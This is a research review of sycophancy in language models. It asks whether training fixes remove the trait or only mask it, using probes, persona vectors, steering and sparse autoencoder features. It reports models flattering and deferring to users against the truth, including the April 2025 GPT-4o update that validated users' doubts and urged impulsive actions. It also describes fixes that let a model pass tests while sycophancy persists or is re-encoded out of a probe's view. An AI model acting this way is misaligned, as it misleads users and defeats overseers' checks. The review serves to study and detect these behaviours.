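# Do sycophancy fixes change language models or mask the trait? Evidence from internal representations

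## Sycophancy, its fixes, and what it means to change or mask a trait

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with a user, deferring to them or praising them more than truth or merit warrants. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their manner from a late phase of training in which developers reward the replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make those two chatbots, have both claimed that their recent models are less sycophantic, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that outsiders still need to check whether sycophancy has fallen, and which kind. If it has, training may have changed how the model arrives at its answers, or it may have removed sycophancy only from the kinds of conversation that the developer tests. Researchers can look for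 the difference because they can now read some concepts from a model's internal state.

The textbook example of sycophancy is factual, with a user stating that Nice is the capital of France and the model agreeing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, argued that social sycophancy matters more. Suppose a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but is still sycophantic because it affirms the person. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social sycophancy, defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to present to others.

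Social sycophancy is common, and people like it. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did, on average. On Reddit posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The same team had people discuss a real quarrel they'd had with someone, using a chatbot, and then write to that person. In the version published in *Science*, as reported in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic chat, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as better. That preference feeds back into training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that in the human preference data developers train on,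 a reply is more likely to win a comparison when it matches the user's views.

### The GPT-4o episode and the kinds of fix

This feedback loop produced a public failure in April 2025, which OpenAI describes in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

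Before launch, offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the new version. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

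Neither repair removed sycophancy from the updated model. The new system prompt left the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and the rollback replaced them with a different set. OpenAI said the older reward signal had held sycophancy in check, which it could have done without removing the trait.

Developers and researchers have since tried fixes at nearly every point where they can intervene. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) sorts training fixes by whether they act on the data, the prompt, the model's internal representations or the reward. Fixes that target particular weights are a fifth kind.

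A data fix changes the training examples. Developers can filter out flattering ones, or add counterexamples and apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), for instance, took ordinary questions, used a language model to insert a user's false belief into each, and paired the altered questions with replies that did not agree with that belief.

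A reward fix leaves the examples alone and changes what training favors. Preference training usually maximizes a reward while penalizing the model for straying too far from where it started. Bhalla and colleagues use the known solution to that problem:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_*$ is the probability after ideal training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the starting model. If raters like flattery, $r$ includes a score for flattery, and training raises the probability of flattering replies along with good ones. The fix replaces $r$ with $r - \lambda s$, where $s$ estimates how flattering a reply is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

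A fix can also act on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Engineers can push them away from sycophancy while the model is in use. They can also push them *toward* sycophancy during training and stop afterwards. Because the push already supplies the sycophancy found in the training examples, the weights don't need to change as much to fit them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes how this can leave a model less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples would.

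All training changes weights, but a weight fix in the narrow sense targets the few that seem responsible for sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* applies corrective training to selected neurons in two small Gemma-2 models from Google.

System prompts are the cheapest fix and, as OpenAI's Sunday night prompt change shows, the quickest, but they are not very dependable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifts when the wording of a question leans one way or the other. Telling a model outright not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model first consider what it would answer under the opposite assumption brought the shift close to zero. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its effect to last once the prompt is removed.

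### Layers, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and that list is the activation. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it:

$$r^{i} = r^{i-1} + f_i(r^{i-1})$$

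where $r^{i}$ is the list after layer $i$ and $f_i$ is what the layer computes. This running sum is the residual stream. Because layers add, something that an early layer writes remains available further up unless a later layer cancels it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a user's opinion enters the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in the early layers, and then biases how later layers retrieve the answer. A small number of early attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the opinion to that token. When the researchers switched those heads off, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact.

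To read a concept from a list of several thousand activations, researchers look for a direction, a vector along which the activations shift as the concept varies. Suppose a layer had only two numbers. The first averages 3 when the user is pressing for a yes and 1 when they are not. The second tracks how well the evidence supports the user's claim and averages 2 in both cases. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so pressure from the user lies along the direction (1, 0). Subtracting averages like this is called the difference-of-means method, and it is one common way to find a direction in real models. The projection of an activation is a single number that measures how far it lies along a direction. For the activation (3, 2), the projection along (1, 0) is 3.

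A probe uses the reading to classify the activation. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold, which could be 2 in the toy layer. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained a probe at every layer of two open models, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic outputs. In Gemma-3, the probes were already accurate in the early layers and performed best at around layers 10 to 15.

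High accuracy means that the information is present at that layer, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they add the direction to the activations or subtract it and see whether the answers change.

### Expression and reliance

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish between expression and reliance. Expression is how strongly a concept is present in a model's activations or outputs. Reliance is how much the model's answer would change if the concept changed. In their example, a model that screens résumés can represent an applicant's gender accurately, but its score should stay the same when only the gender changes.

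Suppose a simple readout represents the model's tendency to agree as a score $s(z) = \langle w, z \rangle + b$, a weighted sum of the activation $z$ with weights $w$, plus a constant $b$. Moving the activation by an amount $t$ along a concept's direction $v$ changes the score by $t\langle w, v \rangle$, so the score doesn't depend on the concept exactly when $\langle w, v \rangle = 0$.

In the toy layer, a sycophantic model might use the weights (1, 1), so that user pressure and real evidence both push its answer toward yes. A fix that changes the weights to (0, 1) makes the answer depend only on the evidence. The layer still represents user pressure along (1, 0), and a probe can detect it as easily as before.

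In the next case, the weights stay at (0, 1) while further training changes the earlier layers. The first number settles at 1 whatever the user does. The second, which used to track only evidence, now also rises by 2 whenever the user presses for a yes. The old probe detects nothing because it reads only the first number, but the answer depends on user pressure again. Fel and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a two-layer linear model. If an intervention blocks a useful concept along one fixed direction and training continues, the model relearns the concept along the direction that the output already reads.

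### Four results of a fix

Suppose, then, that a developer applies a fix and the model passes its sycophancy tests. Four different things could have happened inside.

After a fix, the model may no longer encode the concept, in which case the fix has erased it. The concept may be unused, meaning that the model still encodes it but its answers no longer rely on it. It may be active elsewhere, meaning that the answers no longer rely on it in the tested cases but still do in others. Or it may be re-encoded, meaning that it still influences answers but has moved to a direction that the old probe does not read. The fix has changed the model if the concept is erased or unused, and has masked the trait if the concept is active elsewhere or re-encoded. "Masked" does not imply intent on the model's part. Fel and colleagues avoid the term "obfuscation" for a similar reason, since training bypasses a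 constraint wherever doing so keeps lowering the error.

The predictions below follow from these definitions. Both probe columns refer to whether the probe can tell sycophantic from plain material in a fixed set of texts. The average projection on the model's own replies is a different measurement, and it will fall whenever the model writes less flattery, even if the encoding has not changed.

| What the fix did | Outputs | Old probe | Refitted probe (trained afresh on the fixed model) | Steering |
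|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the concept | Not sycophantic in tests or elsewhere | Near guessing | Near guessing | Subtracting the old direction does nothing; adding it may still produce flattery if later layers respond to it |
| Left it present but unused | Not sycophantic in tests or elsewhere | Works, perhaps slightly worse | Works | Moderate pushes either way change little |
| Left it active elsewhere | Clean in tests, sycophantic on other prompts | Works | Works | Subtracting the direction reduces sycophancy on the other prompts |
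| Re-encoded it | Sycophantic wherever answers still use the concept, which the tests may miss | Weak or near guessing | Works | The old direction does little; the refitted one changes answers |

No single column is conclusive. The old probe fails both when the concept is gone and when it has only moved, so an audit that reuses it can report success in the most worrying case, where the concept is still present. Refitting the probe distinguishes a moved concept from a missing one, but a refitted probe also works when the concept is present and the model doesn't use it. Even if a refitted probe performs near chance, this is slightly weaker evidence that the concept is gone than it looks, because a concept can survive in a form that no weighted sum detects.

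Tests of a model's outputs can miss sycophancy if they cover too few kinds of prompts, even though outputs seem easy to check. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that the model it studied agreed with users on 93% of its sycophancy topics when the prompt took the tone of a casual friend, but on only 5% in a neutral frame and 2% in an expert one. The model would have passed a test that used only the neutral prompts.

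The research literature has a similar gap. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered overt caving on checkable claims, while only 12 covered overt praise of the user's abilities or character. Model rankings can even reverse between benchmarks. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, yet on ELEPHANT the model remained substantially sycophantic in open-ended advice. This suggests that the concept of sycophancy is still active elsewhere in the model's behavior, but output tests can't establish that. Factual and social sycophancy may instead have been separate traits from the start, and training may have dealt with only one of them. In that case nothing was masked, and the developer's claim was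 just too broad.

Steering comes closest to measuring reliance directly, but the steering direction may carry more than sycophancy. When *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* steered its model under neutral prompts, agreement with *correct* statements of hard fact fell from 100% to 70%. A change in answers therefore shows that the model uses something along that direction, which may not be sycophancy. The effect can also depend on whether the trait is added or subtracted. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* found it easier to steer models into sycophancy than out of it. A failed attempt to subtract the trait is thus poor evidence that answers don't rely on it, unless adding it fails too.

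### Why a readable concept is not proof of masking

If a refitted probe still detects sycophancy in a model that has stopped flattering people, that may not be enough to show that the fix only masked the trait.

But a model may need to represent a thing in order to avoid it. Fel and colleagues note that a model must recognize harm to decline harmful requests. Similarly, to correct a user who believes that Nice is the capital of France, a model has to encode both what the user believes and that it is false. The concept of flattery also has honest uses, such as pointing out that a cover letter is fawning or writing dialogue for a courtier. Erasing the concept would make the model worse at these tasks, so a good fix might well leave it readable.

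Fel and colleagues also show that a model can stop using a concept that remains fully readable. They trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds on photographs in which the background always matched the bird, so the background alone was enough to classify them. With ordinary training, the classifier relied on the background alone, and its accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Penalties for relying on the background raised that accuracy to at least 93%. Under several of those penalties, the background could still be read almost perfectly from the original background direction.

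Their experiment on sycophancy gave less clear results. They trained OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected replies. This stage normally makes the model more sycophantic, but when they penalized reliance along a sycophancy direction, sycophancy stayed at its earlier level. The old probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe stayed perfect throughout. This is close to the table's pattern for a concept that is present but unused, with a little drift in how the model encodes it, so the probe results alone don't show masking. A case for masking would need evidence that the answers still change when the concept is moved along its new direction, or that sycophancy returns in conversations unlike the test, in which a user tells the model that its answer to a multiple-choice question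 is wrong.

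## How a sycophancy direction is extracted and read

Every probe result of this kind depends on a sycophancy direction, which in turn depends on the examples, layer and tokens the researchers chose when extracting it. Many sycophancy experiments use a 2025 recipe that produces a persona vector, a difference-of-means direction for a character trait. The recipe requires no hand-labeled replies, only a model that can act out the trait on request.

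### The persona-vector recipe

The method starts with pairs of system prompts, one that elicits sycophancy and one that suppresses it. For example, the first might instruct the model to please the user and agree with their opinions, and the second to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which reproduces the method, opens its eliciting prompts with "You are a Sycophancy assistant" and the contrasting ones with "You are a helpful assistant".

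The model then answers the same questions several times under both prompts. With five pairs of prompts, 40 questions and five replies per combination, each side has 1,000 replies. Because the questions are the same on both sides, their subject matter should largely cancel out when the researcher subtracts one side from the other.

For each reply, the researcher records the residual stream at one layer and averages it over the tokens of the reply. The prompt's own tokens stay out of the average, as they do in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, the average at layer $\ell$ is

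$$\bar h_\ell(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_\ell(x, y_{\le t})$$

where $h_\ell(x, y_{\le t})$ is the activation at the reply's token number $t$. The persona vector is the average over the set $D^+$ of replies to eliciting prompts, minus the average over the set $D^-$ of replies to suppressing prompts:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^+}\bar h_\ell(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^-}\bar h_\ell(x,y)$$

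To read a new reply, the researcher computes its average activation and projects it onto the vector:

$$p_\ell(x,y) = \frac{\langle \bar h_\ell(x,y),\, v_\ell\rangle}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the model answers two questions, A and B, once under each prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reply | Average activation | Projection on the persona vector | Score from a probe |
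|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, sycophantic prompt | (11, 6) | 11.4 | 13 |
| Question B, sycophantic prompt | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 13 |
| Question A, honest prompt | (8, 2) | 6.4 | 0 |
| Question B, honest prompt | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0 |

The average is (7, 5) under the sycophantic prompt and (4, 1) under the honest one, so the persona vector is (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The sycophantic reply to question A projects to 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.4.

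For both questions, the sycophantic reply projects 5 higher than the honest one. But the honest reply to A projects higher than the sycophantic reply to B, because question A raises the projections of both its replies. A single projection is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy, and zero does not mark a neutral reply. Comparing replies to the same question before and after a fix removes much of the question's effect.

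### Probes and the difference of means

A logistic probe learns its direction from labeled examples. It computes

$$P(\text{sycophantic} \mid h) = \sigma(\langle w, h\rangle + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until sycophantic examples get high probabilities and the others get low ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe draws on every training activation, whereas the difference of means uses only the two class averages. The probe can therefore find a direction that separates the classes better.

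In the invented example, a probe with weights in the proportion (−1, 4) gives both sycophantic replies a score of 13 and both honest ones 0, so its AUROC is 1.0. The persona vector's AUROC is 0.75 because it misranks one of the four pairs of one sycophantic and one honest reply. The probe's weight on the first number is negative, even though that number is higher on average in sycophantic replies. The first number varies mostly with the question, and subtracting it cancels that variation.

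Fel and colleagues borrow a pair of terms from neuroimaging for this. The difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A probe is a filter, the direction from which it is easiest to detect the concept. If the concept varies independently of everything else in the activations, the best linear filter is

$$w^\star \propto \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $v$ is the pattern and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, a matrix describing how their numbers vary together. The filter turns away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons. In general, filter and pattern coincide only when activations vary equally in all directions.

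In practice, the logistic and difference-of-means directions differ more for some traits than for others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes were harder to separate. In the invented example, the similarity is about 0.63.

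### Detecting a trait and controlling it

Suppose the later layers in the invented example add the two numbers, and the sum determines how far the model agrees with the user. A push of 5 units along the persona vector adds (3, 4) to the activation and raises the sum by 7. An equal push along the probe's direction adds roughly (−1.2, 4.9) and raises the sum by only about 3.6. Although the probe is a perfect detector in this example, its direction is only about half as effective for steering as the persona vector.

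Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three language models from different families. They built a continuous range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance among examples that share a label, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that behaves like a probe, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction turns into the difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, they measured each direction's effect at the strength where it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by a fixed amount.

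Directions closer to the probe were best for detection, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detection direction in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. For truthfulness, steering with the best detection direction changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means.

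The results for sentiment, the other concept tested, complicate this. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered better than either. Most of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. Neither concept is sycophancy, so these results are a good reason to test sycophancy directions but don't show how well they detect or steer.

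Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they trained against a direction instead of steering along it. On their bird photographs, penalizing the most probe-like direction left accuracy on the worst-scoring group at 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly as they turned the penalized direction toward the difference of means, then leveled off near it. They suggest that the probe-like direction probably covered numbers that barely vary, so the classifier could keep using the ones that do.

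The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. Its probe on Gemma-3's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Steering the residual stream with probe directions raised the share of correct answers after a user's challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%, whereas steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%. Because all of these directions came from probes, the experiment shows that where the model is steered matters, but it doesn't test whether a difference of means would have steered the residual stream better.

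An audit should fit a probe to detect sycophancy, and should also steer along the difference of means if it is meant to test whether the model relies on the trait. If steering along the probe's direction changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the trait.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Persona vectors and probes both start from a named trait, while a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of the few that are active. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds the features back together. Fel and colleagues note that the distinction between filter and pattern applies here too, since the encoder's weights suit detection and the decoder's directions suit intervention.

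Researchers still have to identify which features concern sycophancy, and no single feature may capture it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a crosscoder, a related dictionary that covers two models at once, and compared its features with persona vectors. The closest match to the sycophancy vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.380.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, proposed a way to choose the features. They had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt and then rewrite it three times, more sycophantically each time. Three rewrites in the opposite direction completed a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They ran the replies through Llama 3.1 8B and decomposed the activations at layer 19 into 65,536 features, of which about 91 were active at a time. They kept a feature $j$ as sycophantic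 only if its average activity $\bar a_j$ never fell from one level to the next:

$$\bar a_j^{(0)} \le \bar a_j^{(+1)} \le \bar a_j^{(+2)} \le \bar a_j^{(+3)}$$

A matching rule on the negative levels picked out features of the opposite behavior.

Classifiers using these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with up to 98.3% accuracy. A logistic probe on the unfiltered features did equally well on the original dataset, but its accuracy dropped to between 90.0% and 96.7% on three new sets of scenarios, where the best filtered classifier stayed at 98.3% or above. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the text alone, scored 60.0% to 63.9% on the original dataset. That gap probably overstates the features' advantage, because the correct label was the level that the pipeline had requested, and a judge scored the supposedly neutral replies at 6.04 on average, on a scale from −10 to +10.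 A judge that calls such a reply sycophantic is marked wrong, though its answer may be reasonable.

The steering results are closer. The team set the chosen features to zero, and scored the replies to 50 scenarios by the fraction of three ELEPHANT criteria they met, so lower is better:

| Method | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Best version of cascading features | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| Best system prompt | 0.33 ± 0.24 |
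| Persona vector | 0.43 ± 0.21 |
| Ordinary contrastive features, two versions | 0.45 ± 0.26 and 0.47 ± 0.30 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations across scenarios, the gap between 0.33 and 0.43 is about two standard errors. But 0.33 is the best result from ten versions, and their median was about 0.41, close to the persona vector's 0.43. The case for cascading features depends more on detection and on the fact that a person can inspect each feature. The automatic labels for the selected features are not always reassuring, though, since they include formal honorifics, grandiose claims in role-play, and list markers in German and Russian.

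### Steering as a causal check

A direction $v$ might separate sycophantic replies from honest ones just because it tracks something that accompanies sycophancy, such as length or enthusiasm. Researchers therefore test it by steering, which replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Sycophancy should rise and fall with the strength $\alpha$ while the text stays coherent.

The check needs a control, because almost any push changes a model somewhat, and a small improvement could easily be mistaken for evidence that a probe's direction controls sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* therefore also tested random directions. In the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, Gemma-3 gave 45.1% correct answers after a challenge when pushed along a random direction and 39.6% when pushed along the probe's direction. The random direction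 also did better in Llama 3.2.

Even a clean steering result shows only that the direction *can* change the behavior. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally uses its sycophancy persona vector. Steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Confining the steering to 2,998 connections between components, a small part of the network, still lowered the score to 39.4.

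They then ran the model under a sycophantic instruction and replaced only its projection on the vector with the value from a matching non-sycophantic run. This swap accounted for less than a third of the behavioral difference between the instructions. The rest must depend on other parts of the activation, or on interactions with them. In a separate test of refusal, they disabled the connections that build the refusal signal, and restoring the projection on a single direction recovered 94.2% of what the model had lost. The two tests differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but in this model refusal is captured better by a single direction than sycophancy is.

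A fix could therefore lower the sycophancy projection to the level seen in honest responses and still leave most of the sycophantic behavior in place. Halving the projection also doesn't necessarily halve the sycophancy.

### Separating changed text from changed weights

Any model that reads a flattering letter will represent flattery, no matter who wrote it. This is why the average projection onto the sycophancy direction, measured on a model's own replies, falls when the replies become plainer.

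Researchers can separate the two effects by having both models read the same replies. Let $P(M,R)$ be the average projection when model $M$ reads replies $R$, using the original model's direction throughout. Call the original model $M_0$ and its replies $R_0$, and the fine-tuned model $M_1$ and its replies $R_1$. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$P(M_1,R_1)-P(M_0,R_0)=\underbrace{P(M_0,R_1)-P(M_0,R_0)}_{\text{changed text}}+\underbrace{P(M_1,R_1)-P(M_0,R_1)}_{\text{changed weights}}$$

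The text term holds the reader fixed and changes the replies. The weight term holds the replies fixed and changes the reader. Two invented fixes show why this matters:

| Measurement | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads its own replies | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Original model reads the fine-tuned model's replies | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuned model reads its own replies | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Change due to text | −2.8 | −0.2 |
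| Change due to weights | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Total change | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Measuring each model only on its own replies would show the same improvement for both fixes. Under fix A, the new replies score as less sycophantic in both models. Under fix B, the new replies score almost as sycophantic as the old ones in the original model, but the fine-tuned model's activations no longer show the sycophancy along the old direction. Re-encoding would produce this pattern, so the probe needs to be refitted to check for it.

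Another possibility is that fine-tuning in Fix B shifted all of the model's activations by a constant amount, so that every text projects 2.8 lower. Running both models on a set of plain replies would show whether this happened. If their projections also drop by 2.8, the gap between flattering and plain text is unchanged and the old direction still distinguishes them.

The split between weights and text also depends slightly on which is changed first. Suppose that under fix A the original replies score 7.9 in the fine-tuned model. Changing the model first then gives −0.1 for weights and −2.9 for text, instead of the −0.2 and −2.8 from changing the text first. If the two orders disagree by much more than this, the new weights affect the scores of some texts more than others, and a single figure for either effect would be misleading.

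A pure text effect does not mean that the fix was superficial. The fine-tuned model writes different words because its weights differ, and the decision to flatter may come before the first word of the reply. Chen, Ying and colleagues found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that the user's opinion, at least, is already in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Taking the reading at that token avoids the problem because both models have seen the same text, so any difference must come from the weights. If the fix is a system prompt, the weight effect is zero by definition, provided that both readings use the same prompt.

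### Choices that move the result

The choice of layer matters, and researchers sometimes make it for practical rather than scientific reasons. Bohacek and colleagues used layer 19 because it was the only layer of their model with a public sparse autoencoder, though they checked the choice afterwards. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested interventions at many layers on held-out questions, then chose layer 15 for a direction taken from the end of the prompt and layer 20 for one averaged over the reply.

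Those two directions also show how much token position can matter. On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior, steering with the reply direction closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%. The interventions also differed in layer and method, so the difference can't be attributed to token position alone. Still, an audit that read only the reply could miss a good part of what drives the behavior.

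The choice of prompts may matter most. When a model is instructed to flatter, its activations can reflect the instruction and the play-acting as well as the flattery. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) extracted directions for three modes of sycophancy twice, once with persona prompts and once with scenarios that drew out the same behavior without instruction. The modes were easy to tell apart in both settings, but the two directions for each mode had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.12. At layer 18, the averages from the persona prompts classified the instruction-free scenarios no better than chance. A persona vector that works on role-played flattery may therefore miss the flattery users encounter, so an audit should test it on replies the model wrote without being told to flatter.

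Finally, the choice of judge to label replies can affect the extracted direction. If a curt reply accepts a user's wrong answer, a judge that scores flattery will rate it near zero, while one that scores deference will rate it high. A probe trained on those labels directly reflects the difference. A persona vector takes its labels from the prompts, but the judge still affects it because researchers use judge scores to choose the layer that steers best.

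## Whether one direction captures sycophancy

A persona vector for sycophancy averages over the behaviors its prompts bring out, which may include both agreement and flattery. If a model represents the two separately, the vector combines them, and a lower reading doesn't show which one decreased.

Suppose agreement lies along one axis and praise along another, and the persona vector points along (0.8, 0.6). If a model's replies average (5, 5), the projection is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. After a fix, the replies average (1, 7), and the projection falls to 5 even though the model now praises users more. Whether a real model could behave this way depends on how much the parts of sycophancy share a direction.

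### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement is repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model calls them brilliant and answers 5, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

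A model that can't subtract would also look sycophantic on this test, so the team kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 neutral attempts and for which the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer. The material was simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, and the team varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. Since praise has no right answer to check against, they introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user brilliant for a subtraction would clearly be undeserved.

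They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each behavior at the end of the reply. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30 onward. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both at every layer, with similarities below 0.2.

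In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the directions misclassified only 42 of 20,000 disagreements as agreement, but 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine. This overlap would matter to an audit because a probe at such a layer measures agreement of any kind. Its reading would fall if a fix merely made the model disagree more often.

Distinct directions could still act through a single mechanism, so the team steered along each one. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change in the targeted behavior across layers, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

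| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is causal evidence, and the selectivity is impressive. But the knowledge filter left the models with almost no sycophantic agreement initially, so the team could only increase it, whereas a fix has to reduce it. The test for praise was also narrow, since the model had to complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier scored the result.

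The team did try to reduce agreement on harder questions, without the knowledge filter. Qwen3-30B agreed with 49.8% of the false claims in a set based on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered that to 45.3% and barely changed genuine agreement, which went from 6.2% to 6.0%. The effect was selective but small, leaving about nine-tenths of the sycophantic agreement. Steering along the praise direction changed agreement by no more than 0.2 points.

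*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found less selectivity. Its direction captured agreement in general, and how much it reduced correct agreement depended on the prompt. The same push reduced agreement with hard facts by 30 points under a neutral prompt, but by only 3 under the casual prompt from which the researchers had extracted the direction. The studies may differ because Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement among their negative examples, which removes some of what genuine and sycophantic agreement have in common.

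The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the direction between them might track falsehood instead of deference. In Gemma-3, at least, deference is more than the opposite of truthfulness. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compared a sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction in that model and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across attention heads. Steering toward truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but did little to stop it abandoning correct answers when challenged, whereas steering against sycophancy reduced those reversals.

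This is consistent with earlier successes in steering "sycophancy" as a whole. A difference-of-means vector computed from examples of several sycophantic behaviors overlaps with the direction for each one, so steering along it can change them all. Its success is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy has only one direction.

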